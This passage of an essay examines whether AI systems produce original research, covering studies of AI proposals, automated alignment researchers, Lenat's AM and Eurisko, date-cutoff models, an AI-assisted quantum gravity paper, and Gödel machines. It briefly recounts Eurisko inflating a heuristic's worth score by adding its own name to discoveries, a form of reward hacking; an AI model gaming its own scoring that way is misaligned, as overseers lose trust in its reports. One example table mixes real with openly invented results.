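|---|---|
| Language model given the proposal and its source | 89% |
| GPT-4o, searching a database of papers | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searching the same database | 51% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 33% |
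| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from memory | 1% |
| OpenScholar, a search system covering 45 million papers | None of 36 |
| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector | None of 36 |

The models could usually recognise a copy when given the original, but they had difficulty finding the original among millions of papers, especially when the copy used different words. The agent from the 2024 study already searched for similar papers to screen out unoriginal proposals, and it discarded only about 1% of them. Newer models may search better, but real proposals are also harder to trace than deliberate copies of a single paper.

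### Measuring how alike the ideas are

Software can compare ideas without understanding them. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common.

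Si and colleagues used this measure on their agent's ideas and counted an idea as a duplicate if it scored above 0.8 against any earlier one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas per topic were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until further batches added almost none.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models repeat themselves in general. The researchers had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, for text such as mottos and product descriptions. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models from the Qwen family once wrote the same motto word for word. If this extends to research, a team that asks several models for ideas will get less variety than it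 expects.

But answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when the ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas still had similarity scores above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real repetition remains. Nobody collected human answers to the same requests, though, so we can't tell whether models are more repetitive than people.

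Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to repeat certain ideas. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Changing the prompt was enough to get more varied answers, which suggests that models can produce other ideas but rarely do.

Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of AI proposals and human papers on twelve topics and found that the AI titles were spread about three-quarters as widely as the human ones. Titles are a crude stand-in for ideas, but this gap is much smaller than 200 ideas surviving out of 4,000 would suggest.

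Similarity scores measure how varied a system's proposals are, and so how much choice a verifier has. Training repeatedly on a system's own output can narrow that range further. The scores don't show whether any proposal is new to the world, since a hundred very different ideas could all be old.

### One proposal and four verdicts

One AI proposal in the 2024 study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", aimed to measure how confident a language model should be in an answer. The model reasons about a question in several ways, and a program links the results in a "resonance graph" according to how well they agree. Strong agreement counts as a sign of confidence.

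The ratings and the source search in this table are real. The other two results are invented to complete the example.

| Measure | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Blind rating | Reviewers gave it an overall score of 6, when the average AI idea got 4.85 | Promising |
| Carrying it out | Suppose it predicts wrong answers better than asking the model how sure it is | Works |
| Similarity | Suppose its closest match among the agent's earlier ideas scores 0.65, well below 0.8 | Distinct |
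| Source search | An expert matched every part of the method to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, who agreed | Copied |

Three of the four verdicts are favourable, but the idea isn't original. Averaging them would be a mistake, because one earlier paper is enough to show that an idea is old, even if reviewers like it and it works well. The proposal's "resonance graph" is what Lin's paper calls a weighted adjacency matrix. A reviewer who knows the field can miss this kind of renaming if they aren't looking for a source.

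An idea can also be new but not worth having, as this one would have been if nobody had found a source for it and the method had failed in every experiment.

### Unpublished questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used unpublished work, as the mathematicians who set First Proof did. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given a different kind of data than before.

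Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and extra money for computing. Each agent had to produce a conference paper, and one of the original researchers then reviewed it. Both reviewers rejected the paper they read, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The persona paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark, and the other paper got 2. Both reviewers said that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. The main problem was that the agents then dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that the model's internal workings offered no usable signal.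 Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion a "proof by example" fallacy.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. They still found a few minor results that interested the reviewers. For example, training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely.

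Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Some of the team's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. However, a second run on the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, and the flaws the reviewers describe would be flaws no matter who wrote the papers.

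### Twenty-eight researchers and a scoreboard

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude agents to look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score on several benchmarks, and posted the result where the others could build on it.

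For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues say that this isn't a direct comparison. The researchers submitted an idea once and never saw its score, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the top score in a large batch of noisy measurements is usually partly luck. A fairer test would show the researchers their scores and let them try again. Still, the agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the improvements weren't just luck.

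The methods were effective, but there is less evidence that they were original. Chen and colleagues had a language model judge score novelty for two of the behaviours. For sycophancy, the agents' winning method scored 39 and the human ideas scored 36. For power seeking, the scores were 42 and 41. When the agents had to discard proposals that the judge considered too familiar, the winning methods' scores rose to 64 for sycophancy and 66 for power seeking. In a separate test of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

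The novelty scores may be unreliable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. In the 2024 study, the best automatic judge of ideas agreed with the experts only 53.3% of the time, though that judge used a much older model.

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic approach, which built on a technique published in 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard way of training a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents' scores kept rising anyway, and exploring a wider range of methods wasn't associated with better results. With a benchmark to guide them, the agents could make a lot of progress by refining methods that people had already invented.

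## Can an AI invent new concepts rather than combine old ones?

Refining known methods can achieve a lot, but some problems need a new idea. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century (just over a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier attributed the difference to an unseen planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained it by treating gravity as the curvature of spacetime instead of a force. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that his theory gave the right number without being adjusted to fit.

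Someone can believe that AI will make discoveries like that of Neptune but doubt that it could have come up with the concept of curved spacetime. The blogger Andy Masley takes roughly this position. He asked Claude how many restaurant avocado toasts would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, and the answer was about half a billion. Presumably nobody had known this before, so although the answer is trivial, he thinks it obvious that AI can produce new knowledge. But he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them.

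### The sceptics' case

The best-known version of this doubt is Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* (2025). Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a straight-A student who became, by his own account, a mediocre researcher. He could answer exam questions but had trouble questioning what he had learned. He thinks language models are similar because they do "manifold filling", which means filling the gaps between what people already know. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the sun was at the centre when nearly everything he had been taught contradicted it.

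People often respond to Wolf by citing move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts at first took for a mistake. Wolf calls it a straight-A answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He thinks the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be inventing a game as good as Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025).

Wolf also predicted that AI would soon find a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but he said this wouldn't count, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute his main claim. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture did produce new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, which refutes his smaller claim that no model had done so. It also contradicted what experts believed, so the model wasn't behaving like one of Wolf's "yes-men on servers".

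Wolf's CRISPR example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that biologists had seen CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed editing genes with it 25 years later. But biologists who noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 didn't yet know what they did. Their role in immunity wasn't demonstrated until 2007, five years before the gene-editing proposal. The proposal looks more like a quick application of a recent finding than a challenge to an old belief.

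van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, which summarises a white paper from Mihaela van der Schaar's group at Cambridge, offers a reason for the limitation. The group accepts that models can combine ideas and explore a defined problem deeply. It argues that they struggle to revise the problem itself, and that the cause lies in their training objectives and in how optimisation works.

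A base model trained on astronomy written before Copernicus would predict that text less accurately if it gave much probability to a moving Earth. Training by reward has a similar effect when the question is fixed. If the task is to calculate Vulcan's orbit and a program scores the answer, a model earns no reward for saying that Vulcan doesn't exist.

But this shows only that models won't change a problem by default. The same model could work out the consequences of a moving Earth if someone asked it to, and a verifier could reward the result. The group itself claims only that this ability doesn't emerge naturally from current training, and proposes ways to encourage it.

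The physicist David Deutsch has a more fundamental objection, set out in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). Following Karl Popper, he holds that people form theories by guessing an explanation and then criticising it, not by extracting theories from observations. In the essay he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19. He wasn't surprised when the year 2000 came, because he knew how calendars work and had never relied on the pattern.

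Language models would also have predicted the 20, because their training text includes explanations of calendars as well as dates. Deutsch's argument is stronger for explanations that nobody has written yet. He says a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. Astronomers who failed to see Vulcan could easily vary that explanation by giving the planet a smaller mass or a different orbit, but they could not adjust general relativity in this way.

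Deutsch doesn't rule out machines inventing new concepts. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that in September 2025 Sam Altman asked him about a future GPT that worked out quantum gravity and could explain its thinking. Deutsch agreed that it would count as artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.

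### Searching through the rules

All three sceptics assume that changing the rules of a field is a different activity from searching within them. Geraint Wiggins, a computer scientist, examined this assumption in 2006 in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, which turns Boden's three kinds of creativity into something close to mathematics. Somewhat simplified, his account of a creative system has these parts:

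- U, the universe of every concept that anyone could describe, sensible or not
- R, the rules that pick out the concepts acceptable at present, which together form the current conceptual space
- T, the strategy for getting from known concepts to others
- E, the standards for judging whether a concept is worth having

In Wiggins's framework, exploratory creativity means repeatedly applying a search strategy and keeping the concepts that meet some standard. Transformational creativity means changing that strategy or the rules that define which concepts are allowed. But the rules and strategy have to be written in some language, so one can search the expressions in that language for new rules and strategies. This search needs its own rules, strategy and standards, so it has the same form as the search for concepts. Wiggins therefore concludes that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity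 in a space of rules and strategies.

Suppose a community knows only the counting numbers and zero. U contains every expression a − b, and R allows only those where a is at least as large as b. The strategy T subtracts any number from any other, so it soon produces 3 − 5, which is in U but violates R. Wiggins calls this an aberration, and valuable aberrations are a good reason to change R. One level up, the system compares possible rules for subtracting a larger number from a smaller one.

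| Rule | 3 − 5 | Adding 5 back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no answer | None | Impossible | Nothing breaks, but x + 5 = 3 has no solution |
| The answer is zero | 0 | 5 | Adding 5 no longer undoes subtracting 5 |
| Admit every a − b, and treat a − b and c − d as equal when a + d = b + c | A new number | 3 | The old laws hold and the equation has a solution |

The last rule makes 3 − 5 equal to 0 − 2, because 3 + 2 = 5 + 0. It also leads to results it wasn't designed to produce, which is a good sign that the new concept is worth keeping. For example, if the usual laws of multiplication still hold, (0 − 1) × (0 − 1) has to be 0 − 0 − 0 + 1, so minus one times minus one is one.

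Wiggins's result is a good answer to the claim that no search could ever change the rules, but it doesn't show that the search is feasible. In the example, whoever wrote the last row of the table had already supplied most of the new concept by choosing to treat expressions as numbers. If L can't express that idea, no search through L will find it.

Judging a new rule also takes much longer than checking a result under an existing one. A calculator can check a subtraction, but to judge a new rule someone has to explore what it makes possible. Chinese mathematicians had rules for adding and subtracting negative numbers about two thousand years ago, yet some of the best European mathematicians of the sixteenth century still called such numbers absurd or fictitious. An automatic check based on their opinion would have rejected negative numbers.

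### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat had built a program that invented concepts long before Wiggins wrote this down. His Automated Mathematician, or AM, which he described in his 1976 Stanford thesis, started with 115 simple concepts such as sets, lists and equality, and with no numbers. It also had about 250 heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next and what counts as interesting). Each concept was a small program in the language Lisp, with notes on its examples, its relatives and its estimated worth. AM worked like this:

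1. It took the most promising task from a list, for example finding pairs of lists that are equal.
2. It ran the heuristics that applied to the task and recorded the results.
3. If a heuristic noticed something unusual, AM created a new concept, often by altering an old definition.
4. It estimated the new concept's worth and added tasks about it to the list.

Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and their remainders are equal. AM tested random pairs of lists and found that hardly any were equal. One of its heuristics was to weaken a test that nearly always fails, so AM deleted the part about first items. The weakened test compares only the remainders, then the remainders of those, until a list runs out, so any two lists of the same length pass. AM got the idea of number from this sameness of length.

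AM then found addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic suggested looking at extreme cases, so AM collected the numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two. It then conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way. It also found Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. All of this was personal novelty, since mathematicians already knew it, but AM had started from much less than a language model does.

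AM then began to produce more and more unproductive concepts. Lenat's first explanation was that its heuristics suited sets and lists but were less useful for numbers, and that AM couldn't invent new heuristics. His next program, Eurisko, treated heuristics as concepts too, so it could change them. In Wiggins's terms, it could search for a better T.

This failed at first. A heuristic took far more Lisp code than a mathematical definition, and small changes to that code nearly always produced nonsense. Lenat made progress only after he designed a new language that divided each heuristic into many small, meaningful parts. Eurisko then won a national tournament of a spaceship war game in 1981, and again in 1982 under changed rules, with Lenat regularly removing its bad ideas. It also designed the three-dimensional chip whose patent Boden mentions.

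In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984) concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp. Lisp grew out of the mathematics of functions, so a short Lisp program is often a meaningful mathematical idea, and deleting a line often leaves another one. As AM moved away from its starting point, its definitions grew longer, and a random change to a long definition is usually worthless. AM's success therefore depended heavily on a fit between language and domain that people had supplied.

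Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna were harsher in the same year. They found mismatches between Lenat's descriptions of AM and the details he had published about the program, which made it hard to tell how much AM had discovered and how much Lenat had built in.

Eurisko also showed what can go wrong when a system can change its own standards. One new heuristic's worth score quickly rose almost to the maximum. Lenat found that the heuristic had been looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Putting the score out of the system's reach prevents this, but then the system can't discover that the score measures the wrong thing.

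Language models have a much better language for expressing concepts than Lenat did. English and modern code can express ideas in every field that people have written about, and a small change to an English sentence usually still means something. A model can also define a new word and then use it. But Lenat and Brown's explanation of why AM stalled may still apply, because English and code fit the concepts that people already have, and nobody knows how common good ideas are beyond those.

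### Models that stop at a date

A direct test would be to hide a known conceptual advance from a model and see if it finds the idea by itself. Wolf suggests a similar test in his essay, using a recent discovery that the model shouldn't know about yet, but admits that it is hard to arrange because models train on nearly everything. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model only on text up to 1911 to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

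Several groups have built models that could be used this way. In late 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights each and training cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Its main purpose is to study what people used to think. In April 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

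Talkie's developers tested it on computer programming, which didn't exist in 1930, by putting a few example programs in the prompt. It did much worse than a similar model trained on modern text and solved only very simple problems. In one of them, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This suggests that it could apply the idea of an inverse, but that idea was already well known in 1930.

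Michael Hla tried the physics version in 2026 with a smaller model trained on text from before 1900. When he described to it the experiments that led to quantum theory and relativity, the model sometimes answered that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly and called these answers glimpses of intuition. A model that produces many muddled answers will occasionally produce one that resembles modern physics, and a reader who knows modern physics will pick it out.

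Even a clear success is unreliable if later text has leaked into the model's training data. This can happen when old books have new introductions or footnotes, or when libraries record the wrong date. If one token in 100,000 of talkie's training text came from misdated documents, that text would include 2.6 million tokens written after the cutoff date, or about 26 books. Its developers found that an early version contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and that the released version contains some about the Second World War and the United Nations. They also used modern models to help train it for conversation, and one version wrote in listicles afterward.

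The person who writes the prompt can also reveal the answer. For example, asking a model what someone in a falling lift would feel is a large hint towards general relativity. Gowers's idea of counting the hints an expert would need applies here, because a model that needs ten hints hasn't done what Einstein did.

The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it seems. By then Einstein had published special relativity and his argument that gravity is equivalent to acceleration and bends light, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry. A 1904 cutoff would make the test much harder, because a model would have to question whether two distant events can be simultaneous for everyone.

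Failure is just as hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a model trained only on that text will be weak for reasons unrelated to its ability to invent concepts. Most physicists alive in 1911 would also have failed the test.

### A candidate theory of quantum gravity

Fourteen months after Altman put his question to Deutsch, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity. He is the only listed author, but he says in the paper that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra. The collaboration lasted many months and used about 400 million tokens.

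Physicists usually try to combine gravity with quantum mechanics by choosing a fixed spacetime and quantising small ripples in it, called gravitons. This gives infinite answers when they try to make the calculation more precise. Chandrasekaran starts instead from a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. The data on the diamond's boundary determine what happens inside, and the constraints of general relativity limit which data are possible. He solves these constraints first and quantises what remains. He then joins neighbouring diamonds by matching their data and summing over every state of their shared boundary.

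He reports that each of these sums is finite. For the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, he gets a finite answer even though expanding in powers of Newton's constant G before summing gives an infinite one. Simple integrals can behave the same way. The area under 1/(x(1 + Gx)) from x = 1 to infinity is ln((1 + G)/G), which is about 4.6 when G is 0.01. Expanding in powers of G first gives a leading term equal to the area under 1/x, which is infinite.

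The paper comes closest to a new concept with its clock. Without a fixed spacetime there is no outside clock, so Chandrasekaran follows a light ray along the edge of the diamond and measures how far it gets before reaching the corner. Gravitational waves distort the rays and change the reading, so in four dimensions a limit on the reading also limits the waves, and he argues that a diamond of bounded size has only a finite number of independent states. In a simpler two-dimensional theory of gravity, the same kind of limit still allows infinitely many states.

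Much of the rest has clear precedents, as Chandrasekaran's introduction shows. Other physicists had worked out how to specify a solution using data on light cones, how to include the position and orientation of the boundary, and how to glue regions together. Four months earlier, *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026) had quantised this type of data with related algebraic methods, but only for small disturbances. Chandrasekaran claims to have removed that restriction.

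Reactions were mostly hostile. Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports that Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, thinks the paper comes nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity. He also had Claude review it, and Claude listed more than ten problems. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that Oppenheim has a rival theory. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, said that the paper contains no testable hypotheses and overlaps with published ideas. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder, calling it an interesting project that would once have taken years of work.

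The most specific objection comes from a critic quoted in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), who says the paper assumes as an axiom that its results don't depend on the choice of coordinates, without proving that a consistent theory with this property exists. That would be serious, because Chandrasekaran uses this property to derive the finite number of states. Xataka adds that the theory covers only space without matter, that one step in the argument for those states is described in a footnote as heuristic, and that nothing in the theory can be measured yet.

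The paper has succeeded only in checks against other theories. It recovers the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, a known correction to it, and Einstein's equations at large scales. A correct theory would have to pass these checks, but nobody has measured a black hole's entropy. Science 2.0 makes a useful comparison with general relativity, which explained Mercury's known orbit and then predicted how much starlight would bend near the sun, a figure astronomers tested during the 1919 eclipse.

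Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismisses the paper in his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, mainly because he has seen thousands of similar claims fail. That is a good reason to expect failure, but it isn't an argument about this paper in particular, and one of his readers replied that the paper explains its ideas clearly. Woit argues more convincingly that physicists have no check like a Lean proof of an important theorem, which assures readers that a long manuscript written by AI contains something of value. He therefore advises waiting for a short paper that clearly explains a new idea.

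Even if the theory is right, that won't show that GPT-6 Astra invented its concepts. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), in an earlier project about black holes Chandrasekaran chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged which answers mattered, while the agents calculated, tried alternatives and reviewed arguments. If he worked the same way here, the clock was probably his idea, and the project wouldn't meet the condition Deutsch accepted, that the model itself solve the problem and explain how.

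Other physics results from 2026 have a similar history. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger and his colleagues turned to OpenAI's models after he had stalled on a conjecture about gluons, the particles that bind atomic nuclei. The conjecture concerned a process that physicists had sometimes presumed impossible. Strominger said he felt at one moment that he "was working with a creative person", but added that this was only a feeling. Woit's *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes a proof by Nathaniel Craig and GPT-6 Astra about putting the particles of the weak nuclear force on a grid, a problem about fifty years old. Craig proposed extending a method from 1998, and Astra led the proof. Woit found this work far more interesting than OpenAI's mass-produced mathematics, partly because Craig had apparently never written about the subject.

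None of these cases is a clear example of a machine inventing a concept. They also don't show that machines can't invent one, because in each case a person had already decided what the problem was.

### Einstein had sources too

A reader of Masley's post objects that nobody has shown humans create concepts from nothing. Einstein had predecessors, and negative numbers developed piecemeal over centuries. History supports the objection. Hendrik Lorentz published the central equations of special relativity in 1904, and Einstein learned the geometry he needed for general relativity from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Even Copernicus, Wolf's main example, knew that some ancient Greeks had believed the Earth moves.

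This reply works against the claim that combining old ideas can never produce a new concept. Like Turing's reply to Lovelace, it doesn't show that machines can do what people did. It also becomes empty if any use of existing material counts as recombination. By that standard, every book is a recombination of old letters, and the term no longer distinguishes Einstein's work from routine work.

A new concept changes which questions people can ask, and it can do so even if all its parts are old. Lorentz had treated the slowed time of a moving body as a mathematical device and assumed that the universe still had one true time. In 1905, Einstein dropped the true time but left the equations nearly unchanged. Physicists could then ask questions that had made no sense before, and some old questions, such as how fast the Earth moves through the ether, stopped making sense.

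The two views make different predictions. If models only fill gaps, they should do well on advances that joined known ideas and fail on those that dropped a shared assumption, even when experts would have needed equally long hints for both. If invention is just extensive recombination, success should depend on the length of the hints and not on the type of advance. Researchers could test this on dozens of historical discoveries, using models with the same size and training but different cutoff dates, as long as they controlled for leaks of later information and published the failures.

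New problems would provide better evidence, because no text written after the discovery could have leaked into the model's training data. One such problem is to find the definition that Alpöge thinks is missing from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a model proposed this definition without being told what to look for, and the definition shortened the proof and helped with unrelated problems, the gap-filling view would be very hard to defend. Mathematicians could measure within days how many lines of Lean the definition saved, but they would probably need years to find out whether it is useful elsewhere.

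## Can self-improvement be planned step by step, or must it be open-ended?

Mathematicians can take years to judge a new definition, but a self-improving system has to decide much sooner whether to keep a change it has made to itself. One ideal is ordered improvement, in which every version ranks above the last according to a fixed goal or a proof. The other is open-ended improvement, in which goals and products change and nobody has a final ranking in advance. Biological evolution is the usual example of open-ended improvement, since no standard for ranking bacteria would have included flight.

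Yampolskiy explains why ordered improvement may be hard to achieve, though it is attractive because nothing gets worse. A change that makes a general-purpose program better at one task may make it worse at another, so people may not agree on how to rank the versions. The path to a much better program may also lead through worse ones, in which case a system that accepts only immediate improvements would never reach it.

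Ordered improvement can also stall. Yampolskiy imagines a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop changing.

### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest form of ordered improvement in 2003. His Gödel machine, which he named after the logician Kurt Gödel, changes its code only after proving that the change will pay off. It starts with a program for its task, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its utility, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then works like this:

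1. The task program does its job while the searcher goes through possible proofs.
2. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some specific new code now gives higher expected utility than keeping the present code and searching on.
3. If it finds one, the machine switches.
4. The new code takes over, including any changes to the searcher.

The proof accounts for the chance that further search would find an even better rewrite, so it also shows that waiting would be a mistake. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. The proof covers everything the new code will do later, including further rewrites, so the machine doesn't need one program to improve the improver, another to improve that one, and so on.

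Some changes suit this method well. Suppose the machine sorts 1,000 addresses by comparing every pair, which takes 499,500 comparisons. Merge sort would take fewer than 10,000. One can prove that both algorithms return the same list, and the axioms about the hardware then determine how much time the switch saves.

Most useful changes can't be proven beneficial in advance. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model agent that gets an extra tool for testing code. A tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another. The effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and nobody can describe those precisely enough to prove that the tool will help.

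*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proves that improvement is undecidable in general, which means that no program can judge every possible modification correctly. A Gödel machine can still work, because it needs proofs only for the changes it makes, but it will pass over good changes that it can't prove are beneficial. Its proofs also depend on its axioms, so if those describe the world wrongly, the machine may prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

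The search for proofs is also far too slow in practice. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no feasible version could be built until capable language-model agents arrived. The best-known later systems test their changes instead of proving them.

### A score instead of a proof

In Matt Mahoney's improving sequences, each program outputs a successor with a higher score. Mahoney uses this score where Schmidhuber uses a proof. An endless sequence of this kind is easy to construct if the goal doesn't matter. For example, Peter de Blanc's machine builds copies of itself with ever higher model numbers. If the goal were a high model number, the machine would improve forever and each copy would be guaranteed to score higher than the last, but the result would be worthless.

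Useful goals often leave no room for improvement once they're achieved. Computers have solved checkers, for example, so a program that plays it perfectly can't get better. But *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proves that a fixed goal can be inexhaustible. For any given system whose possible outputs a program can list, the paper constructs one test with infinitely many levels, each of which takes the system more work than a limit chosen beforehand. To set a level, a program lists everything the system could output within that limit and accepts only answers that aren't on the list. The system would have to work harder and harder to pass, but the answers are arbitrary strings. Since an inexhaustible goal may not be worth pursuing, and a goal worth pursuing may not be inexhaustible, designers need one that is both.

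### Stronger and stronger theories

Mathematics seems to offer such a goal. Let T₀ be the usual axioms for whole-number arithmetic. In 1931 Gödel showed that if these axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction, they can't prove their own consistency. Mathematicians can add the missing statement as a new axiom and repeat the step:

T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

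Each theory proves something the one before it couldn't. The sequence continues past all the finite stages. Its positions are numbered by ordinals, and the first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω. T_ω combines all the finite stages, T_{ω+1} adds the statement that T_ω is consistent, and so on.

Alan Turing studied these sequences in his doctoral thesis, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. A computer can't write out infinitely many earlier theories, so at stage ω it needs a program that generates them one by one. Many programs can do this, and Turing found that the choice greatly affects what the later theories can prove. He considered statements that every whole number passes some mechanical check, such as Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. If such a statement is true, some choice of program for stage ω produces a theory at stage ω+1 that proves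 it.

The program that does this for Goldbach's conjecture contains a trap:

1. It lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, but checks another even number before each one.
2. If it finds an even number that isn't a sum of two primes, it breaks the pattern and lists the theory that is supposed to come after the whole list.
3. The combined theory would then contain an axiom stating its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it would be inconsistent.
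4. The next theory has an axiom stating that the combined theory is consistent. It can therefore prove that the program never breaks the pattern, so Goldbach's conjecture is true.

This proof doesn't help anyone who doubts the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the proof comes from an inconsistent theory and is worthless. To trust the proof, we would first have to know that the program never breaks the pattern, which amounts to knowing that the conjecture is true. Turing recognised this problem and thought that choosing the right program required what he called intuition.

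In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced the consistency statements with a stronger principle. Roughly, if a theory can prove of each number separately that it has some property, the next theory includes the statement that all numbers have it. Feferman showed that every true statement of arithmetic becomes provable at some stage, provided the right programs are chosen for the infinite stages. In the same year, he and Clifford Spector showed that some sequences of theories run through every ordinal that a program can describe and still leave some true statements unproved.

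No program can pick a path of theories that together prove every truth of arithmetic. If one could, another program could list everything the theories on that path prove, and the list would contain exactly the true statements of arithmetic. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a list.

Results like these don't show that human mathematicians can do something no machine can, though people sometimes use them to argue this. The argument would work only if people could always recognise the right path, and nobody has shown that they can. A machine can also add consistency statements as a person would, and get very far.

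It does follow that any mechanical procedure that never adopts a false statement will miss some truths forever. To reach more of them, a system has to adopt new axioms that its existing ones don't justify, and those new axioms may be false. Set theorists already take this risk when they judge a proposed axiom partly by its consequences.

This limit matters little for most open problems. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis needed only Lean's three standard axioms, so a stronger theory wasn't what had been missing. (Stronger axioms can still save time. Gödel pointed out in 1936 that they make some existing proofs enormously shorter.)

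### Defining open-endedness

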